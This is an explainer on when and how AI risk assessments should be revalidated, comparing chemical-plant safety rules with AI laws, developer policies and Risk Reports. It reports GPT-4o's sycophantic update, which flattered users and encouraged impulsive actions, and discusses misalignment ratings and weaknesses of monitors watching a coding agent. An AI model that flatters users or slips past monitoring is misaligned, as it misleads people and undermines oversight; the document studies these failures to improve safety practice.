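CCPS has the team evaluate the previous analysis before deciding how to revise it. The team first considers the analysis's scope, its method and the information it used. It then looks for logic errors, inconsistencies and unrecorded hazards.

Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, mistakenly left out the contractor platforms, where the filters against biological weapons had been off since May 2025. According to The Next Web, roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges, and the setting that switched off the filters also switched off logging.

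Nothing about these platforms changed between February and March, so a reviewer in March who asked only what had changed would have missed the gap. To find it, the reviewer would have had to go back to the scope and ask where else people could reach the models. This is a good reason to judge the old analysis separately from the list of changes, even when the list is short.

For AI, the team should also re-examine the tests behind each conclusion. If testers learn that a tool was broken during an evaluation, a low score from that evaluation no longer supports any conclusion, and the team has to find the worksheet rows that relied on it.

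### Updating or starting again

CCPS distinguishes an "Update", in which the team keeps the earlier worksheets and revises them, from a "Redo", in which it works through the system afresh. A team can also combine them, redoing one part and updating the rest. Three questions guide the choice:

- Have the requirements changed significantly?
- Is the previous analysis deficient or unacceptable?
- Have there been too many changes, or has operating experience brought significant revelations?

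CCPS also has teams consider how long it has been since the last redo. After several updates in a row, some worksheet rows may have gone unexamined for fifteen years because no change affected them.

Updating an analysis instead of redoing it can save less time than expected. The diagram of the coding agent had eight flows. If the company has since added two and altered three, an update covers five flows under eight guide words. At ten minutes for each of the 40 combinations, that takes just under seven hours. Redoing all ten flows takes a little over thirteen. The full analysis requires one or two more sessions, but it also lets the team see how the new flows affect the old ones. For an agent that can change the company's own codebase, the extra sessions are worth the time. Primatech also notes that redoing an analysis can be easier than making many edits to it.

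The CCPS questions can also be applied to Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. The requirements had changed because the company had rewritten two of its capability thresholds. The February report was deficient on the contractor platforms, and new information had come to light, including incidents in cybersecurity tests. By these criteria, at least the sections on biological weapons and misalignment needed a redo.

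The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, judged almost all of the August report's 186 pages to be meaningfully new. He had been sceptical of periodic reports but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed a lot that it didn't have to.

### Recording the result

A good record shows which parts the team re-examined, which it carried over, and why it thought those still held. Without this, the next team can't tell whether someone checked a row last month or just carried it over.

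Anthropic's policy has a partial equivalent, in which each Risk Report must look back at the previous one and describe noteworthy changes in safeguards, changes to the safety Roadmap and any goals the company missed. Anthropic also promises to revisit decisions to use new models internally between reports, and to discuss whether they still appear reasonable given what it has learned since. This last commitment is unusual and valuable, because companies often review decisions that went badly but can learn just as much from those that turned out well by luck.

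### The intervals

OSHA's five-year interval is a maximum. Primatech cites a 1996 letter in which OSHA told Chevron that a company may need to revalidate sooner. Primatech gives its own examples of reasons to revalidate early, including a large number of accumulated changes, doubts about the quality of the last analysis, and a merger of companies that used different approaches. If a company revalidates early, the next five-year period starts from that earlier date.

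Other industries have comparable limits on the time between reviews. The EU's Seveso III Directive, which covers sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances, requires operators to review their safety reports at least every five years. EU law requires operators of nuclear installations to reassess safety at least every ten years. That reassessment covers ageing equipment, operating experience, recent research and newer international standards, so a reactor that hasn't changed can still need improvements.

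AI laws and policies schedule three kinds of review. A model reassessment checks whether a model is acceptably safe now. A policy review checks whether the policy's thresholds and rules are still right. A compliance audit checks whether people followed the rules, whether or not the rules are good. A developer that tests every model on time with a broken test would pass a compliance audit and still know very little about how safe its models are.

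New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, requires a yearly policy review, as does California's SB 53. The table groups the main reassessment intervals by purpose.

| Job | Rule or policy | Interval | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassess the system | US chemical rule | 5 years at most | Revalidation of the process hazard analysis |
| | Seveso III Directive | 5 years at most | Safety report for a site with major-accident hazards |
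| | EU nuclear safety law | 10 years at most | Safety of the whole installation |
| | Anthropic's policy | 3 to 6 months | Risk Report on all covered models, with a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication |
| | EU Code | 6 months at most, with three exemptions | Updated Model Report for a developer's most capable models |
| | California's SB 53 | 3 months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Summaries for the state of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use |
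| Review the policy | California's SB 53 | 1 year at most | The developer's safety framework |
| | New York's RAISE Act | 1 year at most | The developer's safety framework |
| Review the policy and audit compliance | EU Code | 12 months at most | Whether the framework is adequate and whether the developer has followed it |
| Audit compliance | US chemical rule | 3 years at most | Whether the employer complies with the rule |
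| | Anthropic's policy | About 1 year | Outside check of the main procedural commitments |

The chemical rule also sets shorter intervals for some of the things an analysis relies on. OSHA requires employers to certify every year that their operating procedures are current and accurate, and to give operators refresher training at least every three years. These requirements take much less work than a revalidation, but they keep a team's assumptions about procedures from going unexamined for five years. An AI developer could similarly confirm every month that its filters are running everywhere, without redoing the argument that the filters are sufficient.

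Google DeepMind's first safety framework, from 2024, scheduled evaluations partly by development progress. The company aimed to evaluate its models after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. This schedule fits the pace of development better than fixed dates, but outsiders can't tell when an evaluation is due.

Policies tend to change faster than the yearly reviews require. Anthropic's policy went through five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some of this change is healthy, because rules written for chat interfaces won't suit agents that run commands. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that language models were essentially chat interfaces when the company wrote the first version in September 2023.

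If a company changes its thresholds between two assessments, readers can't easily tell whether the models became safer or the test became easier. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people who want to build them. The Next Web reports that it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic's August report found that its models may give people who want to build such weapons significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold.

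The new wording may well describe the danger better. Thezvi thinks it describes a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering no others, and wants a much higher bar for loosening rules while a decision is pending. A developer could partly address these concerns by judging its models against both the old and the new threshold in the first report after a change, so readers can see what difference the wording made.

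### The exemptions in the EU Code

Under the EU Code, a developer can skip the six-month update to a Model Report in three cases:

- The model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances (such as its tools and the access it has) haven't changed since the last report or update.
- The developer will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
- For each risk it has identified, the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already passed a full assessment.

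The second exemption is sensible. The new model will need its own report, and the same specialists would have to write both.

The first is harder to defend, because attackers adapt even when the model stays the same. The developer may notice that a filter has become less effective and update the report, as the Code's separate rules on changes require. If it doesn't notice, the six-monthly review would have made it check. Under a better exemption, the developer would briefly confirm that neither the model nor the threats and safeguards around it have changed.

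The third exemption depends heavily on the older assessment. If that assessment was flawed, the same flaw could affect the assessment of every model that the developer judges to be similarly safe. The developer should at least re-examine the older assessment from time to time, as a chemical company does before an update.

The six-month limit may also matter less often than it appears to, because it applies only to a developer's most capable models. A company that releases a better model every seven weeks might replace its top model long before the update is due, while customers keep using the older one.

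### Anthropic's missed deadline

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month limit. This small delay is the best-documented case of an AI developer missing a reassessment date.

The company then clarified the rule's ambiguous definition of the interval and extended the interval from three months to six to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation".

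The first change was needed because an interval can run from the start of one evaluation to the start of the next, or from one completion to the next, and the two can differ by several weeks. OSHA's rule avoids this ambiguity by counting from the completion of the analysis.

The second change also addresses a real problem. The EU Code suggests 20 business days for an evaluation, which would take up nearly a third of a three-month cycle, and rushed testers are likely to miss capabilities and so underestimate the risk.

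Still, Anthropic lengthened the interval by three months in response to a three-day delay. It could have kept the shorter interval and allowed an extension of, say, two weeks, with a written reason and a limit on the use of new models in the meantime. The drawback of the longer interval is that it can span several releases, as it would have between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.8. The company tested each of them at release, but a release test is narrower than a reassessment of all the models and safeguards together.

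The company deserves credit for disclosing the three-day lapse, which nobody outside it would otherwise have known about. Reporting a small lapse also makes a company more believable when it says it had none.

### Have the Risk Reports appeared on time?

Anthropic has so far kept to the six-month limit between Risk Reports. The policy that introduced the reports took effect on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic published the first one that month. The second came out on 14 August, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported the same day. Even if the first report appeared on the day the policy took effect, the second came ten days before the deadline.

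The August report's coverage date was 15 July, exactly 30 days before publication and the earliest the policy allowed. Anthropic narrowly met both limits. Coverage dates were fairly new, since the August report lists them among the changes to the policy since February.

Two reports make only one interval, which is too few to say much about Anthropic's reliability. The third is due by 14 February 2027.

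A publication date is also the easiest part of the commitment for outsiders to check. GovAI values the reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. The EU's Model Reports and California's summaries on internal use go to regulators, so the public can't even check whether they arrive on time.

### What a review on a fixed date can find

Some problems, such as slow drift, never produce an event that would prompt a reassessment. Suppose the company with the coding agent exempts one team's sessions from monitoring because the alerts are a nuisance. The exemption covers only 2% of all sessions, so nobody would repeat the hazard analysis. After ten such exemptions for different teams, 20% of sessions are unmonitored. Each manager who approved an exemption saw only 2%, but a team that compares the current system with the original analysis would see the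 full 20%.

Testing methods also improve while a model stays the same, so a model that failed a task in January may succeed in June. Tests can stop being informative, too. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's clearest evaluations no longer register capability gains because models already score so well on them. A developer therefore can't rely on rising scores on such a test to trigger a reassessment.

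How much a model appears to have improved can depend on the measure used. Anthropic uses a model it calls Model 2 internally and has no plans to release it. According to thezvi, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest released model at the time, on the company's capability index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how far models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

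Model 2 also supports the case for periodic reports. Anthropic didn't release the model, so there was no system card, and the public learned of it from the August Risk Report. Anthropic's policy does require a separate analysis of an internal model, but that requirement depends on the company first judging the model significantly riskier than earlier ones. A report due every few months regardless of that judgement gives the company less room to put off assessing the risk.

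Events elsewhere can change an assessment too. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web, the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it chose the higher rating because recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. This was a reasonable use of a scheduled review, since the incidents were a reason to trust the arguments less even though none of them had failed.

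Later evidence can also be reassuring. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, evidence from after the release of Claude Opus 4.6 made up for the weak case in the February report. A developer that never revisited its first assessment would have the right conclusion but a weak argument for it, and would probably reuse that argument for the next model.

### Out of date between reports

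The system keeps changing between scheduled assessments, so a report can become outdated before the next one is due. If Anthropic publishes its third report on the last permitted day, the previous report's coverage will have ended seven months earlier. Separate analyses of new models can fill part of this gap, but they don't reassess everything together.

A report is already slightly out of date when it is published. Thezvi remarks that a one-month lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like quite a while. A report may mention events after its coverage date, but Anthropic doesn't guarantee that this information is complete, so readers can't assume that nothing else happened between that date and publication.

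Outside review takes longer still. Nikola Jurkovic, Tim Hua and Beth Barnes of METR reviewed the August report's section on misalignment. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was published on 20 October, 97 days after the coverage date. They call the review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. A deeper review would probably have taken longer. A developer on a three-month cycle could be publishing its next report by the time outsiders finish checking the previous one.

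The simplest remedy is to date individual claims. For example, the claim that filters run on every platform should carry the date someone last tested it. Readers could then see that one claim was tested a week ago and another five months ago, which a single date on the cover would not show.

### Rushed before the deadline

A deadline makes people complete a reassessment, but they may do it badly. Anthropic cited this risk when it lengthened its interval to six months in 2024, and its August 2026 report suggests that the problem remained.

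Before publishing that report, Anthropic had its model Mythos 5 compare the draft section on misalignment with internal messages, documents and code. In a 24-minute review, the model judged the section candid overall but criticised one part as more reassuring than the full record supported. It also noted that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly. According to The Next Web, Anthropic called the criticisms fair and thought two of them would have been worth addressing in more detail given more time, but it published the report anyway.

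The 30-day limit on coverage dates may have added to the pressure. Anthropic could have waited ten days and still met the six-month limit, but after 14 August it would also have had to move the coverage date forward and check what had happened in the extra days. The rule keeps reports current but leaves little time in the final month. Allowing a short supplement a few weeks later would ease the pressure, as long as the report listed the unfinished points and gave a date for them.

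Developers could also spread out the work. When OSHA introduced its chemical rule, it required employers to complete a quarter of their first analyses by May 1994 and another quarter in each of the next three years. The order depended on factors such as the extent of the hazards and the number of employees who could be affected. The revalidations could then fall due in different years. A developer could likewise reassess biological weapons one month and sabotage by its own models the next, then spend the last month on how the parts affect one another. The earlier sections would be somewhat older on publication day, but a careful assessment done six weeks before is usually more useful than one rushed to be current.

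### Copied from the last one

A team working from last year's report will tend to edit it, which is efficient and is the intended method for an update. Editing becomes dangerous when the team treats the old list of hazards as complete and spends its effort revising the wording under each heading.

The August report contains much new material, but thezvi describes its eight pathways to harm from misaligned models as "a list we've seen before". He doubts that ruling out those eight rules out all other pathways. He also notes that most of what went wrong at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in was incidental harm, which fits poorly with a list built around deliberate sabotage, and he finds it odd that the report leaves cyberattacks out of its main threats.

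Keeping the list may have been right, since a stable list makes reports comparable and an established threat can remain real after readers tire of it. But the team should have to justify the list at each revalidation. It could start by writing down, without consulting the old report, the five worst things that have happened at any AI developer since the last review, and then check whether the list covers each of them. If one doesn't fit, the team should redo that part of the analysis rather than stretch an old heading to cover it.

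## How changes to a model trigger a reassessment

Engineers keep changing the system between scheduled reassessments, and someone has to decide which changes need a new analysis. Chemical plants do this through management of change, a procedure for screening every proposed change before anyone makes it. The rules for AI models cover fewer changes, and some rules allow the assessment to be done after the change.

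### What a plant considers before a change

Paragraph (l) of OSHA's chemical rule requires written procedures for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures, and for changes to facilities that affect the process. The employer must address five matters before any such change. Suppose a product manager wants the coding agent to work for eight hours at a stretch instead of 30 minutes. The five answers might be:

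| What the rule asks about | Answer for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Technical basis | Large tasks fail because the agent runs out of time |
| Effect on safety and health | The monitor reads the log only after a session ends, so harmful code merged in the first minutes could run for nearly eight hours before the monitor sees it |
| Changes to operating procedures | The safety team needs a way to inspect a session while it is running |
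| Time period | A two-week trial, after which the limit automatically returns to 30 minutes |
| Authorisation | The head of the safety team |

This change doesn't alter the model or the monitor, but it increases the monitor's delay from half an hour to eight hours. The company could fix this by having the monitor read the log during the session. It would probably miss this fix if it only asked whether the agent worked well for eight hours.

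The time period for a change is easy to neglect. People approve a temporary change more readily because it is temporary, and if nobody ends it, it becomes a permanent change that the company never properly considered. An automatic expiry date is a simple way to prevent this.

The employer must also inform and train affected workers before the changed part of the process starts up, and update any documents that are no longer correct. If a modification is significant enough to change the written information on the process, the plant needs a separate safety review before startup. The rule doesn't require a new hazard analysis for every change, so a ten-minute conversation might be enough for a small change, while a large one might need a HAZOP.

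### What counts as a replacement in kind

The only changes exempt from this screening are replacements in kind, which OSHA defines as replacements that satisfy the design specification. A plant can replace a worn-out pump with another that meets the same specification without filling in a form, but it must fill one in if the new pump delivers twice the flow, even if that pump fits the same pipes.

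A frontier model has no design specification in this sense. The nearest thing is what the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU Code calls a model specification, which describes how the developer intends the model to behave, including the principles it should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, and what it should refuse to do. Unlike the pump's specification, it does not limit what the model can do, so a new model could follow it perfectly and still be far better than its predecessor at finding flaws in software.

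A strict definition of "replacement in kind" for AI would cover only the same weights, running with the same prompt, tools, limits and safeguards on equivalent machines. Even such a replacement can go wrong. In August 2025, a configuration error on some of Anthropic's servers made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into some answers to English questions, although nobody had retrained the model. A developer should therefore run a fixed set of comparison tests before treating a change of machines as a replacement in kind. It should never treat a new version of the model as one, even if it is numbered as a minor update.

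A change that isn't a replacement in kind needs only screening, and most changes would pass in a few minutes, so developers who edit prompts and settings every day wouldn't have to reassess the model each time. The exemption for replacements in kind should be narrow, because a change that nobody screens can't reach the people who would recognise the danger.

### Changes that can make an analysis stale

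At least six kinds of change matter for a model, and only one of them involves training it:

| Change | Example with the coding agent | What may no longer hold |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | The company trains the agent on past security repairs | Tests showing that the agent can't find flaws in the gateway |
| New tools | The agent gets an email account | The assumption that all outside traffic passes through the gateway |
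| More computing at run time | Fifty copies try each task, and the company keeps the best result | Scores from tests that allowed one attempt |
| Edited system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request) | A new line tells the agent to avoid interrupting engineers | The expectation that it asks when a task is unclear |
| Altered safeguards | The monitor switches to a cheaper model | The measured share of harmful sessions it catches |
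| Wider internal use | Researchers let the agent edit training runs | The list of losses, which didn't include damage to future models |

More computing power can greatly raise an agent's chance of completing a dangerous task, because it allows more attempts. If an agent succeeds in 2% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64%. The agent also needs to recognise which attempt succeeded, but this is usually easy when the task is breaking into a computer. Evaluators who gave this agent only one attempt would have rated it nearly harmless.

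A change to the system prompt can matter just as much. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company blamed an unauthorised edit to the system prompt that had bypassed its normal review, and promised stricter checks on prompt changes. A company that reviews new models thoroughly but lets employees edit prompts without review is therefore checking only some of the changes that can affect how its models behave.

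Wider internal use is the easiest of the six to miss, because it may not involve an engineer. A manager can let another department use the agent without any change to the code. The log of technical changes won't include this, so the company also needs a record of who may use the agent and for what.

### Many small steps

A trigger needs a baseline as well as a size. Suppose a developer conducts a full assessment whenever a capability score rises by 20%, and each update raises the score by 5%. Starting from a score of 50, the first four updates look like this:

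| Update | Score | Gain over the previous release | Gain over the last full assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 55.1 | 5% | 10.3% |
| 3 | 57.9 | 5% | 15.8% |
| 4 | 60.8 | 5% | 21.6% |

Suppose each update raises a model's test score by 5%, and a 20% increase triggers a reassessment. If the developer compares each update only with the previous release, no update triggers a reassessment, even after the score has doubled. If the comparison is with the model at its last full assessment, the fourth update does, since 1.05<sup>4</sup> is 1.216. The developer should run the test before releasing that update, or users will already have the more capable model when the reassessment is triggered.

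Even with the right baseline, a trigger based on percentage gains in a test score can stop working once the score is high. If the trigger is a 20% gain, a model that scores 85% would need to reach 102%, so the trigger can never fire again. The developer could count failures instead. Going from 85% to 92.5% halves the failures, which may matter a great deal if the questions the model was still failing test the steps that stop an attacker.

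Percentage gains also depend on the scale, and the numbering of a capabilities index is arbitrary. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, OpenAI's models gained only 6% in the nearly nine months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and at that pace a 20% gain would take more than two years. The 6% doesn't mean that the newer model is 6% more capable or more dangerous. A better trigger would be success at particular tasks, such as breaking into a network that earlier models couldn't enter.

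No single score would reflect the other changes in the table. An agent that improves by 5%, gets an email account and works for longer sessions may need a new analysis even though each change passed its own screening. The person who screens the next change should therefore see a list of everything that has changed since the last full assessment and check whether its conclusions still hold given all the changes combined.

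### Triggers in the EU Code

Measure 1.2 of the Code describes two levels of work. At the lighter level, the developer runs quick evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points that it chooses and justifies in its safety framework. The European Commission suggests defining these points by time, training compute, development stage, user access, compute used at run time or what the model can access. If the results are worrying, the developer must investigate more broadly or deeply, or conduct a full assessment.

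A full assessment is compulsory before a model reaches the market. Under Measure 7.6, it is also compulsory when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its argument for why the risks are acceptable. Examples include material changes to:

- the model's capabilities or tendencies, for instance through further training or more computing at run time;
- its access to tools;
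- how people use it or build it into other systems.

New evidence and incidents also trigger a reassessment. The developer doesn't have to repeat parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate, so giving a model a new tool doesn't necessarily require redoing every biology test.

This handles small changes well because the developer must ask whether the argument in its Model Report still holds, regardless of the size of the latest change. The report must also list foreseeable conditions under which the argument would fail. For the coding agent, these might include reaching the internet by any route other than the gateway, or succeeding at finding unknown flaws in network software. If one of these conditions occurs, the developer has grounds for an update. Listing them before there is a launch to protect is one of the best ideas in the Code, because it is much harder to argue later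 that a listed condition never mattered.

Before a developer puts a deliberate change to a model on the market, it must finish the full assessment and the updated report. This is close to the chemical rule. A developer acting in good faith can still send the AI Office an interim version of the report and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later.

For other changes, the developer has "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the grounds for an update. Some delay is unavoidable when outsiders discover a new way to use the model, but it is harder to justify when the developer decides to let an internal agent edit training runs. Such a decision can require an update because the Code also covers the developer's own use of the model, but the requirement to finish the update before making the change applies only to changes that reach the market. Developers should also finish the update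 before making deliberate internal changes.

### The "similarly safe or safer" test

The Code reduces some duties for a model that is about as safe as an older one, which Appendix 2 calls a safe reference model. The older model can qualify if it completed a full assessment with acceptable results and the AI Office received its report, or if it was on the market before the Code was published. In both cases, the developer must also have enough information about the older model and no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

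The new model then has to pass three checks for each risk:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
- On quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard a minor increase if it doesn't materially increase the risk.
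- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards, and has no other reasonable grounds, that would suggest a material increase in risk.

The developer must also leave a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information. These requirements are sensible for a single comparison, and they are stricter than a capability score alone because they cover safeguards and new scenarios.

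Comparing models in a series is less safe. Suppose model B scores slightly above model A, and model C slightly above model B. C may fail a comparison with A because the increases add up, but pass if the developer can use B as the reference instead. The requirement that the reference model has completed a full assessment seems meant to prevent this. However, a model that qualifies as similarly safe can skip outside evaluators and still go through the rest of the process and submit a report, and the Code is unclear on whether such a model can serve as the next reference. The AI Office could close this gap by ruling that it can't.

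A reference model may also turn out to be less safe than the developer believed. The developer then has six months to find another reference model or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped for the newer model. At OpenAI's pace after GPT-5, a developer could release three more models in that time. The newer model may share the fault, so the developer should examine that model immediately.

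### Triggers at the developers

Anthropic promises an analysis outside its regular series of Risk Reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. The second is when it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has analysed publicly. It must then publish an analysis within 30 days of that determination.

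The baseline for public releases is a problem because the earlier analysis can be in a Risk Report, a system card or another public document. Anthropic publishes a system card with each major release, so the baseline can move up every time, and a series of small changes may never trigger a reassessment. Version 2 of the policy, from 2024, was better because it measured from the last model that had undergone a comprehensive assessment. The system cards do provide some analysis of each small step, but not necessarily of the combined change since the last Risk Report.

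The 30 days for internal models run from Anthropic's determination, not from the day employees start using the model. A company that takes two months to make that determination could publish its analysis three months after deployment and still meet the deadline. A simpler rule would start the 30 days on the first day of internal use and have the company publish a short analysis even if little has changed.

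Even a well-defined trigger depends on someone noticing that it has been met. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling in the rate of AI progress, relative to both the expected rate and the fastest rate seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* (2026), the company acknowledged in a filing that it had not always recognised significant acceleration immediately and might miss it again. Acceleration is difficult to measure, and by the time three generations have established a trend, the models that produced it have been in use for months.

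Anthropic partly avoids this delay by also counting expected progress, as it did when it told investors it had met the threshold. A trigger based on expectations can prompt a reassessment early enough to be useful, but outsiders are unlikely to be able to check it.

OpenAI also acted on a suspicion on 7 August 2026, when it paused internal work on its model Astra because early evaluations suggested that the model might reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (2026). Work could resume only after it moved to stricter security controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded on 1 September that Astra did meet the threshold, so waiting for certainty would have meant another 25 days of work under the weaker controls. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws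 and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks the existing safeguards report doesn't address. Its examples include new frontier models, significant internal agents, changes in deployment such as releasing the weights, and small updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. A developer has to test small updates to find the unexpectedly capable ones.

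"Critical" is the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so once a model has reached it, no higher threshold remains to trigger another assessment of the same risk. *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds that largely dated from 2023. The EU Code avoids this problem by requiring developers that define risk levels to always include at least one that their model hasn't reached.

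Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework requires a risk assessment for the first external release of a new frontier model. Later versions need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. The company must judge what is meaningful, and a version with weaker safeguards but the same capabilities might not trigger a reassessment.

California's SB 53 also leaves the developer to judge whether a change is substantial. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments in the report. They must also explain in their safety frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial, which lets readers compare their definitions. Because these definitions can differ, two companies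 can make the same change and only one of them has to publish a report.

### The early triggers based on computing power

The first safety frameworks used a more mechanical trigger, which was growth in effective compute by a set multiple. Effective compute is the computing used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. If a developer uses twice the computing with algorithms that are twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold.

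Anthropic's 2023 policy called for evaluations at every fourfold increase, OpenAI's draft framework of the same year at every twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework at every sixfold increase. How often this would happen depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic gives an illustration in which computing and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, a ninefold increase, and another in which progress is twice as fast, an 81-fold increase. With steady growth, the triggers would fire at these intervals:

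| Increase that triggers an evaluation | At 9 times a year | At 81 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (OpenAI) | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
| 4 times (Anthropic) | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| 6 times (Google DeepMind) | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |

These triggers have an advantage over a fixed schedule because evaluations become more frequent as progress speeds up. Developers also know roughly how much computing a training run will use before it starts, so they can book evaluators in advance.

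Anthropic's original policy combined the fourfold trigger with a sixfold buffer. Evaluations were supposed to show that a model would need at least six times its current effective compute to reach a dangerous capability. Its effective compute could then grow fourfold before the next evaluation and still remain below the danger level. Nobody could measure that distance, so Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in 2024. It had been relying on rough predictions instead, which it thought posed little risk while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale.

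Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger in that revision, alongside a separate trigger for six months' worth of improvements after training. In the 2026 rewrite, it replaced both with regular Risk Reports and a judgement of whether a model is "significantly more capable". OpenAI and Google DeepMind also moved to triggers based mainly on capabilities and deployment.

The change was probably right, since training compute accounts for at most one of the six changes listed earlier. A developer can add tools, let a model think for longer or run 50 copies without a large new training run. Training compute also becomes a weaker indicator of risk as the industry grows. The chairs who drafted the EU Code's safety chapter warned that the AI Act's fixed threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which initially covered a handful of models, might cover hundreds within a few years.

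But the change made the trigger harder for outsiders to verify, because the company decides what "significantly more capable" means, whereas anyone with access to the training records could check, at least roughly, whether effective compute had risen fourfold. A developer could keep a compute multiple as a backstop, so that a large enough training run always leads to a full assessment, even if the quick tests show nothing unusual.

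### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI described what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May. The account is valuable because the problem reached users even though the update had gone through a fairly extensive review.

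The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People tend to like agreeable answers, so rewarding a thumbs-up could make the problem worse.

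Before launching the update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, a trial with a small number of users, and safety evaluations for severe harms. Results from the automated evaluations and the trial looked good. But the launch process had no specific test for sycophancy, although OpenAI's specification for model behaviour discouraged it. The process also didn't yet include research on related problems such as emotional reliance.

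Some expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they hadn't identified sycophancy as the problem. Their impressions conflicted with good test results and users' approval. OpenAI launched the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI completed the rollout on 25 April. By Sunday, 27 April, it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended, so OpenAI edited the system prompt that night as a quick remedy. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Having that version ready limited the damage. Before any update, a developer should confirm that it can undo the update and that the old version will still work with whatever else has changed.

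OpenAI then changed its process in several ways. It promised to:

- treat problems of behaviour, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and the user trials look good;
- give more weight to interactive testing by people;
- add evaluations for sycophancy;
- let some users volunteer to test updates early;
- announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

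The last promise is significant because OpenAI hadn't announced this update in advance, expecting its effects to be subtle. A developer can't exempt minor updates from screening if it learns only afterwards which ones were minor.

The first promise addresses the decision most directly. A vague concern from an experienced tester is fairly good evidence that something is wrong, even if it's weak evidence about what. The company should have been required to find out what the testers were noticing before it launched, which might have taken a few days. It would also help to ask what each test could have detected. The user trial measured whether people liked the answers, and a flattering model will do well on that.

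Safety frameworks mainly cover catastrophic risks, and sycophancy isn't one of them. But the same failure could happen with a catastrophic risk if several training changes that each looked harmless together weakened a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and nobody tested for this effect.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar problem with medical software that uses AI. Manufacturers want to retrain their products on new data, but a significant change to an authorised device normally needs a new submission. Since the law changed in December 2022, the FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without submitting again.

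According to the FDA's guidance for AI software, finalised in December 2024, a plan describes the intended modifications, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks, including how the modifications affect one another. For a hypothetical program that looks for strokes in brain scans, the plan might let the manufacturer retrain it for new types of scanner, provided it still finds at least 95% of strokes in a set of scans that weren't used to develop it, and at least 92% in every group of patients. If the retrained version finds only 91% in older patients, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. Making the program look for tumours as well would require a new submission.

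Fixed limits solve much of the small-steps problem because every version has to meet them, however many versions came before. They also settle what counts as a significant change before anyone has a finished product to sell.

The EU Code already requires something like an outline of such a plan. A Model Report must describe how the developer intends to develop the model over the next six months, how future versions may differ in capabilities and tendencies, what new safeguards the developer plans, and under what conditions the safety argument would fail. But the AI Office doesn't approve this outline in advance, and the developer still can't skip a full assessment when the model changes materially.

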